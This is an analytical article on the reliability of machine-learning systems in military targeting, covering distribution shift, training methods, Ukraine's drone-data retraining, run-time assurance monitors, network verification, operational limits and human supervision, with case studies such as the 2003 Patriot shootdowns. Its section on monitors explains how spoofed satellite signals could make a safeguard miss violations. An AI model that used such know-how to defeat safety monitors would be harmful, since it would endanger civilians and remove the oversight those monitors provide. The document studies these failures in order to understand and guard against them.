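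Simulated images differ from real ones, so training on them creates a distribution shift of its own. Domain randomisation is meant to overcome this by varying the simulator's settings so widely that reality falls within their range. Camus's software randomly picks the resolution, sensor noise, background clutter and vehicle position for every image. The team also varied the ground, because radar waves bounce between it and the vehicle before they return. The table shows how well networks trained only on simulated images classified the real ones.

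| Ground in the simulated training images | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| No bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Flat ground | 79.4% |
| One kind of rough ground (nine kinds tried) | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| All nine kinds mixed | 86.5% |

Training on a mix of the nine grounds worked as well as training on the best single one, and it did not require knowing in advance which one was best. Averaging the outputs of five networks raised the score to 87%. That is a good result for networks trained without real radar images, but networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%.

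The test provides little evidence about performance on new terrain, because the real vehicles apparently all stood in the same field. Camus's team tested the effect of changing the ground only on simulated images. In those tests, networks trained on one kind of ground lost about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on the others, while networks trained on all nine kinds kept their accuracy. The simulator also leaves out some things that change in real conditions, such as a turned turret, an added fuel tank or a nearby tree.

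The results of training on simulated data can depend heavily on how closely the simulation matches the test. An earlier team trained on simulated images and reached almost 95% on real ones, but the makers of that dataset had carefully matched their simulated vehicles to the real ones. Camus and colleagues report that the same approach reached only 66% in a slightly less favourable set-up. An army simulating an enemy vehicle from a few photographs would be in the less favourable position.

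### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training data. If 90% of the images show summer and 10% winter, winter counts for a tenth of the total. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead looks for parameters that do well on the worst distribution in a chosen collection:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all q in Q, of E_q[ loss(θ; x, y) ].

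Here E_q is the average over inputs and answers drawn from the distribution q. Q, called the uncertainty set, contains every distribution the engineers want to be ready for. It might contain all distributions within some distance of the training data. In group DRO, it contains all mixtures of known groups, such as summer and winter. Since the average loss on a mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst group, group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group.

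Suppose model A gets 2% of summer images and 30% of winter images wrong, while model B gets 6% and 10% wrong. If 90% of the training images are from summer, A's overall error rate is 4.8% and B's is 6.4%, so ordinary training selects A. Group DRO selects B because B's error rate in its worse season is 10%, compared with 30% for A. If half the images in a campaign are from winter, A's error rate is 16% and B's is 8%.

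The procedure protects only against the distributions in Q, so a set made of summer and winter gives no protection in a desert. Making Q bigger does not solve this, because a very large set contains distributions that no model can handle, such as one in which civilian and military vehicles look identical. The procedure then gives up accuracy in likely conditions to guard against these.

Adversarial training applies the same idea to each input separately. With A(x) again standing for the set of inputs an enemy can turn x into, it tries to

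minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of loss(θ; x′, y) over all x′ in A(x) ].

In adversarial training, software searches for a small change to each image that makes the model perform badly, and the model then learns from the changed image. Camus's team combined this with domain randomisation, hoping that a network unaffected by small deliberate changes would also be unaffected by small differences between simulated and real echoes. The training protects only against the changes the software tried. For example, the Go program KataGo was trained against one set of ring attacks but still lost to new variants.

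### Do the special methods beat ordinary training?

For years, researchers published new training methods that appeared to do better than ordinary training on unfamiliar data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were unfair, because some teams tuned their own method more carefully than the baseline or did not explain how they chose settings. They compared ordinary training with eight other methods on seven collections of images, giving each method the same network, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts. In each run, they held out one domain, such as sketches, and trained on the rest, for a total of 45,900 networks.

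No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point. When the researchers tuned each method using only data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, the best alternative 67.2% and group DRO 65.5%. Ordinary training can still perform poorly in new conditions. It scored 47.2% on photographs of wild animals from cameras at unfamiliar locations, and the best alternative scored 49.3%.

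An army preparing for a war it has not fought has no data from that war, so it cannot tell which training settings, or which method, will do best there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised the accuracy of ordinary training by about two points when they chose its settings using data from the domain held back for testing.

The special methods do only a little better in more recent comparisons. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) used movement data from smartphones and found no alternative objective that significantly beat ordinary training overall. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks that combined several kinds of input, such as video with sound. For each task, the table compares ordinary training with the best of eight special methods and with a network trained on the target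 conditions.

| Task and inputs | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the target conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen (video, sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults in new operating conditions (vibration, sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions (video, sound, text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

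Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal overall, which seems harsh for the motor task, where switching to the best method gained 8 points. Training on data from the target conditions would have gained 30. One method, MOOSA, beat ordinary training on all four tasks. But the method that did best on the kitchen task came last on the motor task, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. All the methods also did much worse when an input was corrupted or missing, as it would be if a blast damaged a microphone.

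### Have pretrained models generalised, or seen more?

Large pretrained models have raised benchmark scores far more than any special training objective has. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy in 2020. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% on the same collection, using features from a pretrained model and a short description of each style. The description made little difference for the largest models.

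One possible explanation is that the models learned the features that identify a horse in any drawing style. Another is that they saw so many drawings of horses on the internet that a sketch is no longer unfamiliar. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) measured the distance between images of the same class in different domains. On this collection, using pretrained features reduced the distance from 1.37 to 0.54, which would happen under either explanation.

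*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within each standard benchmark are not well separated. It suggests that the tests are too easy for models such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, possibly because the pretraining data already contained the test images or similar ones. The paper does not prove this overlap. A clean test would need conditions known to be absent from pretraining, but developers seldom publish enough about their data for anyone to identify them.

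For many military tasks, it hardly matters whether a pretrained model can handle new conditions or was trained on similar ones. A model that recognises trucks in snow because it was trained on many images of snowy roads is still useful. The difference matters for things that are scarce on the internet, such as infrared video, radar images and vehicles an enemy has kept secret. Even a foundation model pretrained on radar images did badly on new scenes in Shaya's tests. Pretraining is therefore likely to help armies most with ordinary cameras and in ordinary weather.

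### Adapting during use

A system can also adjust to new conditions as it meets them, without labels. Suppose a thermal camera records vehicles at 45°C against ground at 25°C in summer, and at 15°C against −5°C in winter. A detector that flags anything above 35°C works in summer but misses every vehicle in winter. If the software first subtracts the average temperature of recent images, vehicles stand out by about 20 degrees in both seasons, so a threshold of 10 degrees above average works all year.

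The adjustment assumes that the conditions have changed but the mix of objects has not. In a summer vehicle park where vehicles fill 60% of the view, the average temperature rises to 37°C. The vehicles are then only 8°C warmer than average, so the detector misses them all.

More ambitious methods retrain the model on its own answers in the new conditions, usually keeping only those it is confident about. This works if the confident answers are mostly right. The US Air Force's overconfident missile classifier would have learned mainly from its own mistakes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in adaptation during use, but in a weapon it means that the model making the decision is no longer exactly the one that was tested.

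### Ukraine's retraining cycle

Vasankari (2026), a former Finnish naval officer, argues in the dissertation *War Machine Learning* that the main limit on military AI is data rather than algorithms. In one of its studies, a model for sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor, and no training objective could have restored what the sonar did not record. Vasankari also found that learned policies are hard to move into the real world without realistic simulators and operational data, which are lacking. The dissertation rests largely on Vasankari's own six publications, but Ukraine's experience also supports this argument.

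Ukraine has more combat footage than any army before it. Its engineers combined pretraining with fresh examples by retraining publicly available models on data from the front, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Drone video goes into Delta, the military's shared battlefield map. Volunteers, companies and ministry staff label the vehicles and soldiers in it, following common rules that cover details such as resolution and season. A drone maker can then request footage that matches its own product's camera and usual altitude. According to CSIS, it trains its model inside the ministry's protected system, and the data stays there. The finished models are small, so they can run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain.

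The labelled collection has reached 5 million frames and is still growing, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says that a detector trained on these frames processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets. That is higher than the "less than half" that Aero Center's director gave for automatic targeting, but the tasks may differ. The ministry also does not give a false alarm rate or explain how it counted the targets the detector missed.

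The only public figure on how fast updates reach units is for models that recognise drones by sound. The Zvook team needs about a week to collect recordings of a new drone, and can then upgrade all its listening stations remotely. The vision models on attack drones may take longer to update, since a drone already packed in a crate at the front lacks the permanent connection that a listening station has.

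The delay in updating a model matters because the battlefield keeps changing, "every few months" according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. If a major change comes every 13 weeks, a model that takes one week to update is out of date 8% of the time, and one that takes four weeks is out of date 31% of the time. Major changes may also become more frequent. Russia's defence ministry now gives its own drone developers access to combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, so both sides can respond faster to each other.

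In June 2026, a much larger collection became available outside the Ukrainian system. Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, began offering labelled data from more than 500,000 hours of drone footage of the war to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. In DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), its chief executive said the data are ready for training but did not say where the footage came from. A collection like this could give a new model a good start, but it will go out of date unless the company keeps adding to it. The value of Ukraine's method comes from its steady supply of new footage.

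### What frequent retraining costs

Labels are much scarcer than video. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that Ukraine has opened more than two million hours of drone footage to its allies, and that over five terabytes arrive each day. If the 5 million labelled frames were spread evenly over that footage, there would be one for every 24 minutes. Labelling every frame would be wasteful, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The more serious problem is that people can only label what they notice, so the best-hidden vehicles, which the models most need to learn, are also the most likely to be missing from the labels.

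Retraining can also make a model forget what it learned from earlier examples, because ordinary training does nothing to preserve it. A detector retrained all summer on green fields may do badly when the snow returns, even though it coped the winter before. Within a single training run, networks can similarly forget earlier augmentations as they learn from new ones, which *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) tries to prevent. Engineers can mix old examples into each round, which slows training, or keep a separate model for each season. Ukraine's specialised models make the second option easier, but someone then has to choose the right model for the day's conditions.

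Frequent updates leave less time to test each version, so a weekly update that enables a system to detect a new Russian drone could also introduce a fault into every unit's equipment at once.

Finally, data from one war may not suit another. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's training platform, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). British developers will get real images of Russian tanks and air defences, which they could hardly obtain otherwise. But the footage contains no jungle or desert, and many of the cameras are cheap and mounted on small, low-flying drones, so Enabled Intelligence's chief executive overstates its range in saying that it includes "every weather condition, every terrain type". The label "enemy" may also be wrong in another war, since Ukraine and Russia both use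 Soviet-designed tanks, as do many other countries, some of them friendly to Britain.

An army using such a model elsewhere would therefore still need local data, and Stepanenko notes that people have to modify and retrain drone models for new environments. Vasankari suggests that allies could use federated learning, in which each army trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and shares only the parameter changes. This would train the model on more varied data without revealing anyone's footage, but it could not provide examples from places where none of the allies had flown.

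## Can safeguards outside the model limit the harm?

Safeguards outside the model can keep a drone inside an area, stop an aircraft from hitting the ground or end a mission after a set time, however badly the model performs. They do much less to prevent attacks on the wrong target, because detecting that mistake usually requires solving the same recognition problem that the model got wrong.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

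In run-time assurance, a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a verified backup before the system crosses a safety limit. The standard version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally proposed for safely testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The learned controller proposes each action, and the monitor checks whether the system could still reach a safe state afterwards. If not, a switch hands control to the backup.

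The backup can be very simple. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it does not have to do the same job as the controller it replaces. If a learned controller flies a drone through a wood in search of vehicles, the backup might only make the drone climb above the trees and circle.

Suppose a driverless vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s towards a line it must not cross. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. It travels 30 × 0.5 = 15 metres before they respond and 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres while braking. A monitor outside the model therefore has to trigger the brakes at least 105 metres before the line. At 60 m/s, the distance rises to 390 metres.

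This calculation does not depend on how the learned controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers therefore do not have to repeat the safety proof when they change the controller. That would suit an army that retrains its models every few weeks. But Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. A vehicle that keeps triggering its backup may be safe but will accomplish little of its mission.

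The guarantee also depends on the monitor using correct figures. Suppose the vehicle is on wet mud and can brake at only 2.5 m/s². If the monitor still acts at 105 metres, the vehicle will cross the line at about 21 m/s and stop 90 metres beyond it. Here the distribution shift affects the safeguard itself, but engineers can measure braking on mud and set the monitor for the worst surface they expect. The monitor would then act 195 metres before the line, which is safer but interrupts the mission more often.

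### Barrier functions

A switch to full braking can be abrupt. Control barrier functions describe safety limits in a more general way and allow gentler corrections. Let d be the vehicle's distance from the line in metres and v its speed in metres per second. If the brakes respond at once, the vehicle needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the distance it has to spare is

h = d − v²/10.

The vehicle can stop in time as long as h is not negative. Software can keep it that way by allowing only actions for which

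dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. As h gets smaller, the rule forces it to shrink more slowly, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. Among the permitted actions, the software picks the one closest to what the learned controller requested.

With γ = 0.5 per second, a vehicle doing 30 m/s may still speed up 200 metres from the line, but not at 150. At 120 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 90 metres it must brake fully.

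The same method works for any limit that engineers can write as a function of measurable quantities, such as the distance between two aircraft. Finding a suitable h takes one line of algebra for a vehicle on a straight road, but Hobbs and colleagues note that exact safe regions can be impossible to compute for complex systems. Software can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during the mission and intervene if the simulation ends in a crash.

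### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The best-documented military example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

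Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The count, from AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is undated and may have grown. AFRL also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes.

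Auto GCAS's record shows that an automatic override can work in combat aircraft, but it is not evidence about machine learning. Engineers wrote the system's rules and fixed its manoeuvre in advance, and it overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. During the X-62A's dogfights, the backup for the learned controller included human safety pilots.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary pull-up. The designers therefore designed it to pull up only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid hitting the ground.

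Preventing crashes into the ground also suits a simple safeguard unusually well, because a good terrain map stays accurate for years and pulling up is the right response to almost every impending crash. There is no comparable map for checking whether a weapon is about to attack the wrong vehicle, and the software may have no sign that anything is wrong.

### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can also try to prove, before a network goes into use, that it will never give certain outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for an early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers had considered replacing a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft's positions, directions and speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side,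 or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so there are always untested values between the tested ones. A proof covers every value in a stated range. One of the rules that Katz's team checked concerns two aircraft approaching head-on, and applies when

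- the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- it is flying almost directly towards the network's own aircraft
- the aircraft are flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second.

Under these conditions, the network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best option. The team proved that all 42 networks to which this rule applied satisfy it.

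Each network has 300 rectified linear units, each either on or off for a given input. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can check whether any input in the range breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex fixes a unit's state only when it has to, and it can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

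Six of the ten rules held for every network tested. Another held for 41 networks, but the software ran out of time on the other four. One rule failed on 35 of 36 networks, though the team later judged those failures acceptable, and the software reached no answer on another. On the last rule, it found a real fault in a network, whose advice for one input disagreed with the original table. The developers planned to retrain that network.

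The head-on proof applies only to the ranges in the rule, so it does not cover an aircraft 2,000 feet away or a slower one at 1,600 feet. It also assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft's position correctly, and it does not show that following the advice will prevent a collision. Katz and colleagues add that their software rounds numbers as it calculates, so even the proofs are not completely certain.

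### What current tools can verify

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, gave each tool 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, some of which had originally taken days. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108.

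Verification tools can themselves be wrong. In one competition, a tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one such answer. The organisers want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to how useful a proof would be. In some questions about the largest network, only a single pixel could change. Another set involved camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a drone's camera moves between frames.

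Results for image classifiers show that the guarantees weaken quickly. Kaulen trained networks to be easier to verify, using small photographs of ten kinds of object. One network classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and was provably correct on 66.0% when every pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. Another, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2% of ordinary images correctly and was provably correct on 35.5% with changes of that size.

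These proofs do not cover snow, camouflage nets or a new viewing angle, which change pixels by far more than 8 levels. Engineers can write "an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead" as a range of numbers, but nobody can do that for "every picture of a school". Verification is therefore better suited to small networks that steer or brake than to those that recognise targets. Verification can also support run-time assurance. In one set of competition problems, tools must check neural networks that act as safety certificates, much like the function h above, for control tasks with two to six measured quantities.

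### Limits on area, time and targets

An army can also restrict where and for how long a weapon operates, what it may attack and how many times. People who want new rules on autonomous weapons often propose such limits. These limits reduce the harm a bad model can do, but they don't make the model more accurate.

Suppose an armed drone patrols an area where it meets 40 civilian and 4 military vehicles an hour, and attacks whatever its detector flags. In testing, the detector flagged 5% of civilian vehicles and 90% of military ones. Unfamiliar surroundings might raise the civilian figure to 50%. The table shows how many civilian vehicles the drone would attack on average, assuming it has enough ammunition and traffic is spread evenly.

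| Limits on the drone | 5% of civilian vehicles flagged | 50% of civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five hours, whole area | 10 | 100 |
| One hour, whole area | 2 | 20 |
| One hour, a quarter of the area | 0.5 | 5 |
| One hour, a quarter of the area, at most two attacks | Under 0.5 | Under 2 |

In every row, about 36% of attacks hit civilian vehicles at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one. Limits on time and area reduce the number of wrong attacks proportionally, but that number still depends on an error rate that may be unknown. A limit on the number of attacks caps wrong attacks even if the detector is wrong every time. It has to cover the whole force, though, since 500 drones limited to two attacks each could still make 1,000 attacks. It also does not cap deaths, because a single missile can kill dozens of people.

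Choosing an area with few civilians also means that a larger share of the detector's alarms will be right, as on the front line in the earlier example of label shift. A short time limit leaves less time for conditions to change after an officer has checked the area. For example, a road that was empty at noon may be full of families by evening.

Enforcing an area limit requires planning ahead, because a drone that turns back only at the boundary may not have enough battery to get home. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time filters focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. The filter it proposes checks whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle finish its route, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

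Limits on target type are only as reliable as the measurement behind them. An air-defence gun that may fire only at objects approaching faster than 400 metres per second will not shoot at an airliner, provided its radar measures speed correctly. But a rule to attack only tanks adds no protection if the same classifier both selects the targets and determines which objects are tanks.

Self-deactivation disarms a weapon after a set time or when it loses contact with its operator. A timer is much easier to test than a classifier, but it can still fail. If 1% of 1,000 weapons do not deactivate, ten remain armed. Designers must also decide where a disarmed drone will come down, since it can injure people even if its warhead does not explode.

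### When the monitor's data are wrong

A timer and an attack counter can run entirely inside the weapon, where they are hard for an enemy to interfere with. An area limit depends on knowing the weapon's position, which usually comes from satellite signals that an enemy can jam. Without those signals, an aircraft's estimate of its position could drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour, which would put it off by about 500 metres after 20 minutes. The boundary would need a safety margin at least that wide.

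False signals are more dangerous than missing ones, because the monitor may calculate that a drone is well inside its permitted area when it is already over a town. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, argues that earlier guarantees assumed monitors made either no errors or random ones. Engineers can allow for a monitor that randomly misses 1% of violations, but an enemy who controls its inputs may be able to make it miss every violation.

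The monitor can compare the position from satellite navigation with other sensors and abandon the mission if they disagree. But an enemy could then stop attacks by jamming the satellite signals. Where jamming is as common as in Ukraine, a commander would be under pressure to switch the safeguard off.

### Telling a school from a barracks

A monitor cannot determine from a drone's speed, height and location whether the building below is a school or a barracks, even if the position data is perfect. Holding fire would be a simple and reliable backup in many situations, but something has to trigger it. A monitor that triggered it by inspecting the building would need to recognise schools, and engineers would then have to verify a second recognition system.

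Driverless cars have an easier version of this problem. A car should avoid hitting any solid object in its path, so a simple distance sensor can trigger the brakes without identifying the object. A weapon is supposed to hit some objects and spare others that may have the same size, shape and temperature.

A second classifier could act as the monitor, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared faults, which are common in learned components. Suppose each classifier mistakes 10% of schools for barracks. If their errors are independent, both will misclassify only 1% of schools. If they learned the same shortcut from the same images, both could misclassify the same 10%. Using different sensors and methods reduces this risk, but engineers would have to measure how often both classifiers fail together in the conditions where they will be used.

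An army can avoid the recognition problem for some buildings by giving the monitor a list of protected coordinates. Comparing a target's coordinates with the list is easy to program and verify. But the safeguard depends on accurate records, and in Minab the records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A list of fixed sites also does not protect an ambulance or a family on the road.

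## Can a human supervisor catch the errors in time?

A person watching clear video can often recognise an ambulance or a family on the road. To stop an attack on them, a supervisor needs information from outside the system, time to use it, the authority to intervene, and some sign that the case is unusual. A supervisor who sees only a label and a set of coordinates has nothing to compare them with. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) therefore argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a nominal human presence or a formal veto is not enough for meaningful control.

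### Confident errors

A system can save its supervisor time by handling high-confidence cases itself and referring only the rest. The supervisor then never sees the errors the system makes with high confidence. If the US Air Force's overconfident missile classifier had referred only identifications below 80% confidence, a supervisor would probably not have checked most of its errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy improves when people's answers replace those in which a language model has low confidence. The study used GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. On 952 test questions, accuracy rose from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even replacing exactly the right answers would have gained only about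 9 percentage points. Most of that potential gain was lost because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The participants were not experts, who might have corrected more of the errors.

Novelty alarms can flag some confident errors, but they miss many unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. Supervisors can also check a random sample of confident cases. Fifty checks would quickly expose a system that was wrong three times in four. But if 2% of its confident identifications were wrong, 50 checks would find no errors 36% of the time. Whether or not the checks found an error, supervisors would still miss the errors outside the sample.

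### How much time is there per target?

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran, according to Air Force Times. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and twenty teams splitting the work would have about 29 minutes for each.

The real reviewers may have had much longer, because planners can choose and check fixed targets before a war begins. But the calculation also assumes that the teams never rest. If each team works eight hours a day, keeping 20 teams on duty around the clock requires 60. Extra teams also don't supply independent information if they all consult the same outdated record, such as the one for the school in Minab.

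The average also depends heavily on the number of hard cases. Suppose 900 targets take ten minutes each to review and 100 take three hours each, perhaps because someone has to obtain a new image. Twenty teams could finish in 22.5 hours. If 200 of the 1,000 targets took three hours, the same teams would need almost 37 hours. Unfamiliar conditions are likely to produce more hard cases, so a review process that kept up in exercises could fall behind in a war.

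Software can also reduce the number of people available to check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An army could use some of the time saved for extra checks. However, Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that cuts in early 2026 reduced US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

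### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot's software classified objects by rules that engineers had written, so the shootdowns are evidence about human supervision rather than machine learning.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the better-documented case. On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft a coded "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew, which had about one minute to decide, fired and killed both men on board.

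The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered many types worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the crew had no warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used.

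The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but little independent information. According to MIT Technology Review, the control station showed the computers' conclusions as icons. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

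The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills for tracking other aircraft had "atrophied".

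If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded that US Central Command blamed the aircraft's faulty transponder and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing procedures. This is compatible with the British findings, which criticised the procedures themselves.

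In the other shootdown, a Patriot battery killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). In a third incident, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents. It found that the main identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can do serious damage. Patriot shot down an allied aircraft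 on only about one flight in 20,500, but two of the 11 targets it engaged, about 18%, were friendly.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. More control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down already had the power to hold fire. After the accident, engineers could at least narrow Patriot's written criteria, but a learned classifier has no such rule to edit.

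### Automation bias and distrust of correct advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. People can also reject advice they should have accepted, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

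Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes automation bias more likely. But these figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they are a better measure of willingness to follow advice than of error.

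Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the comparison group.

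Both groups appeared to reject correct advice much more often, cadets in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues meant to count only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed, so that keeping a correct answer counted as rejecting correct advice. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice).

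A supervisor may also wrongly reject a system's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence that people had in their first answer went with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that, among 249 people, those who overrated their own ability tended to discount advice they should have taken. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

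Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

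*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks like those in their jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Soldiers have a strong reason to check a target, but they may lack the time or information to do so.

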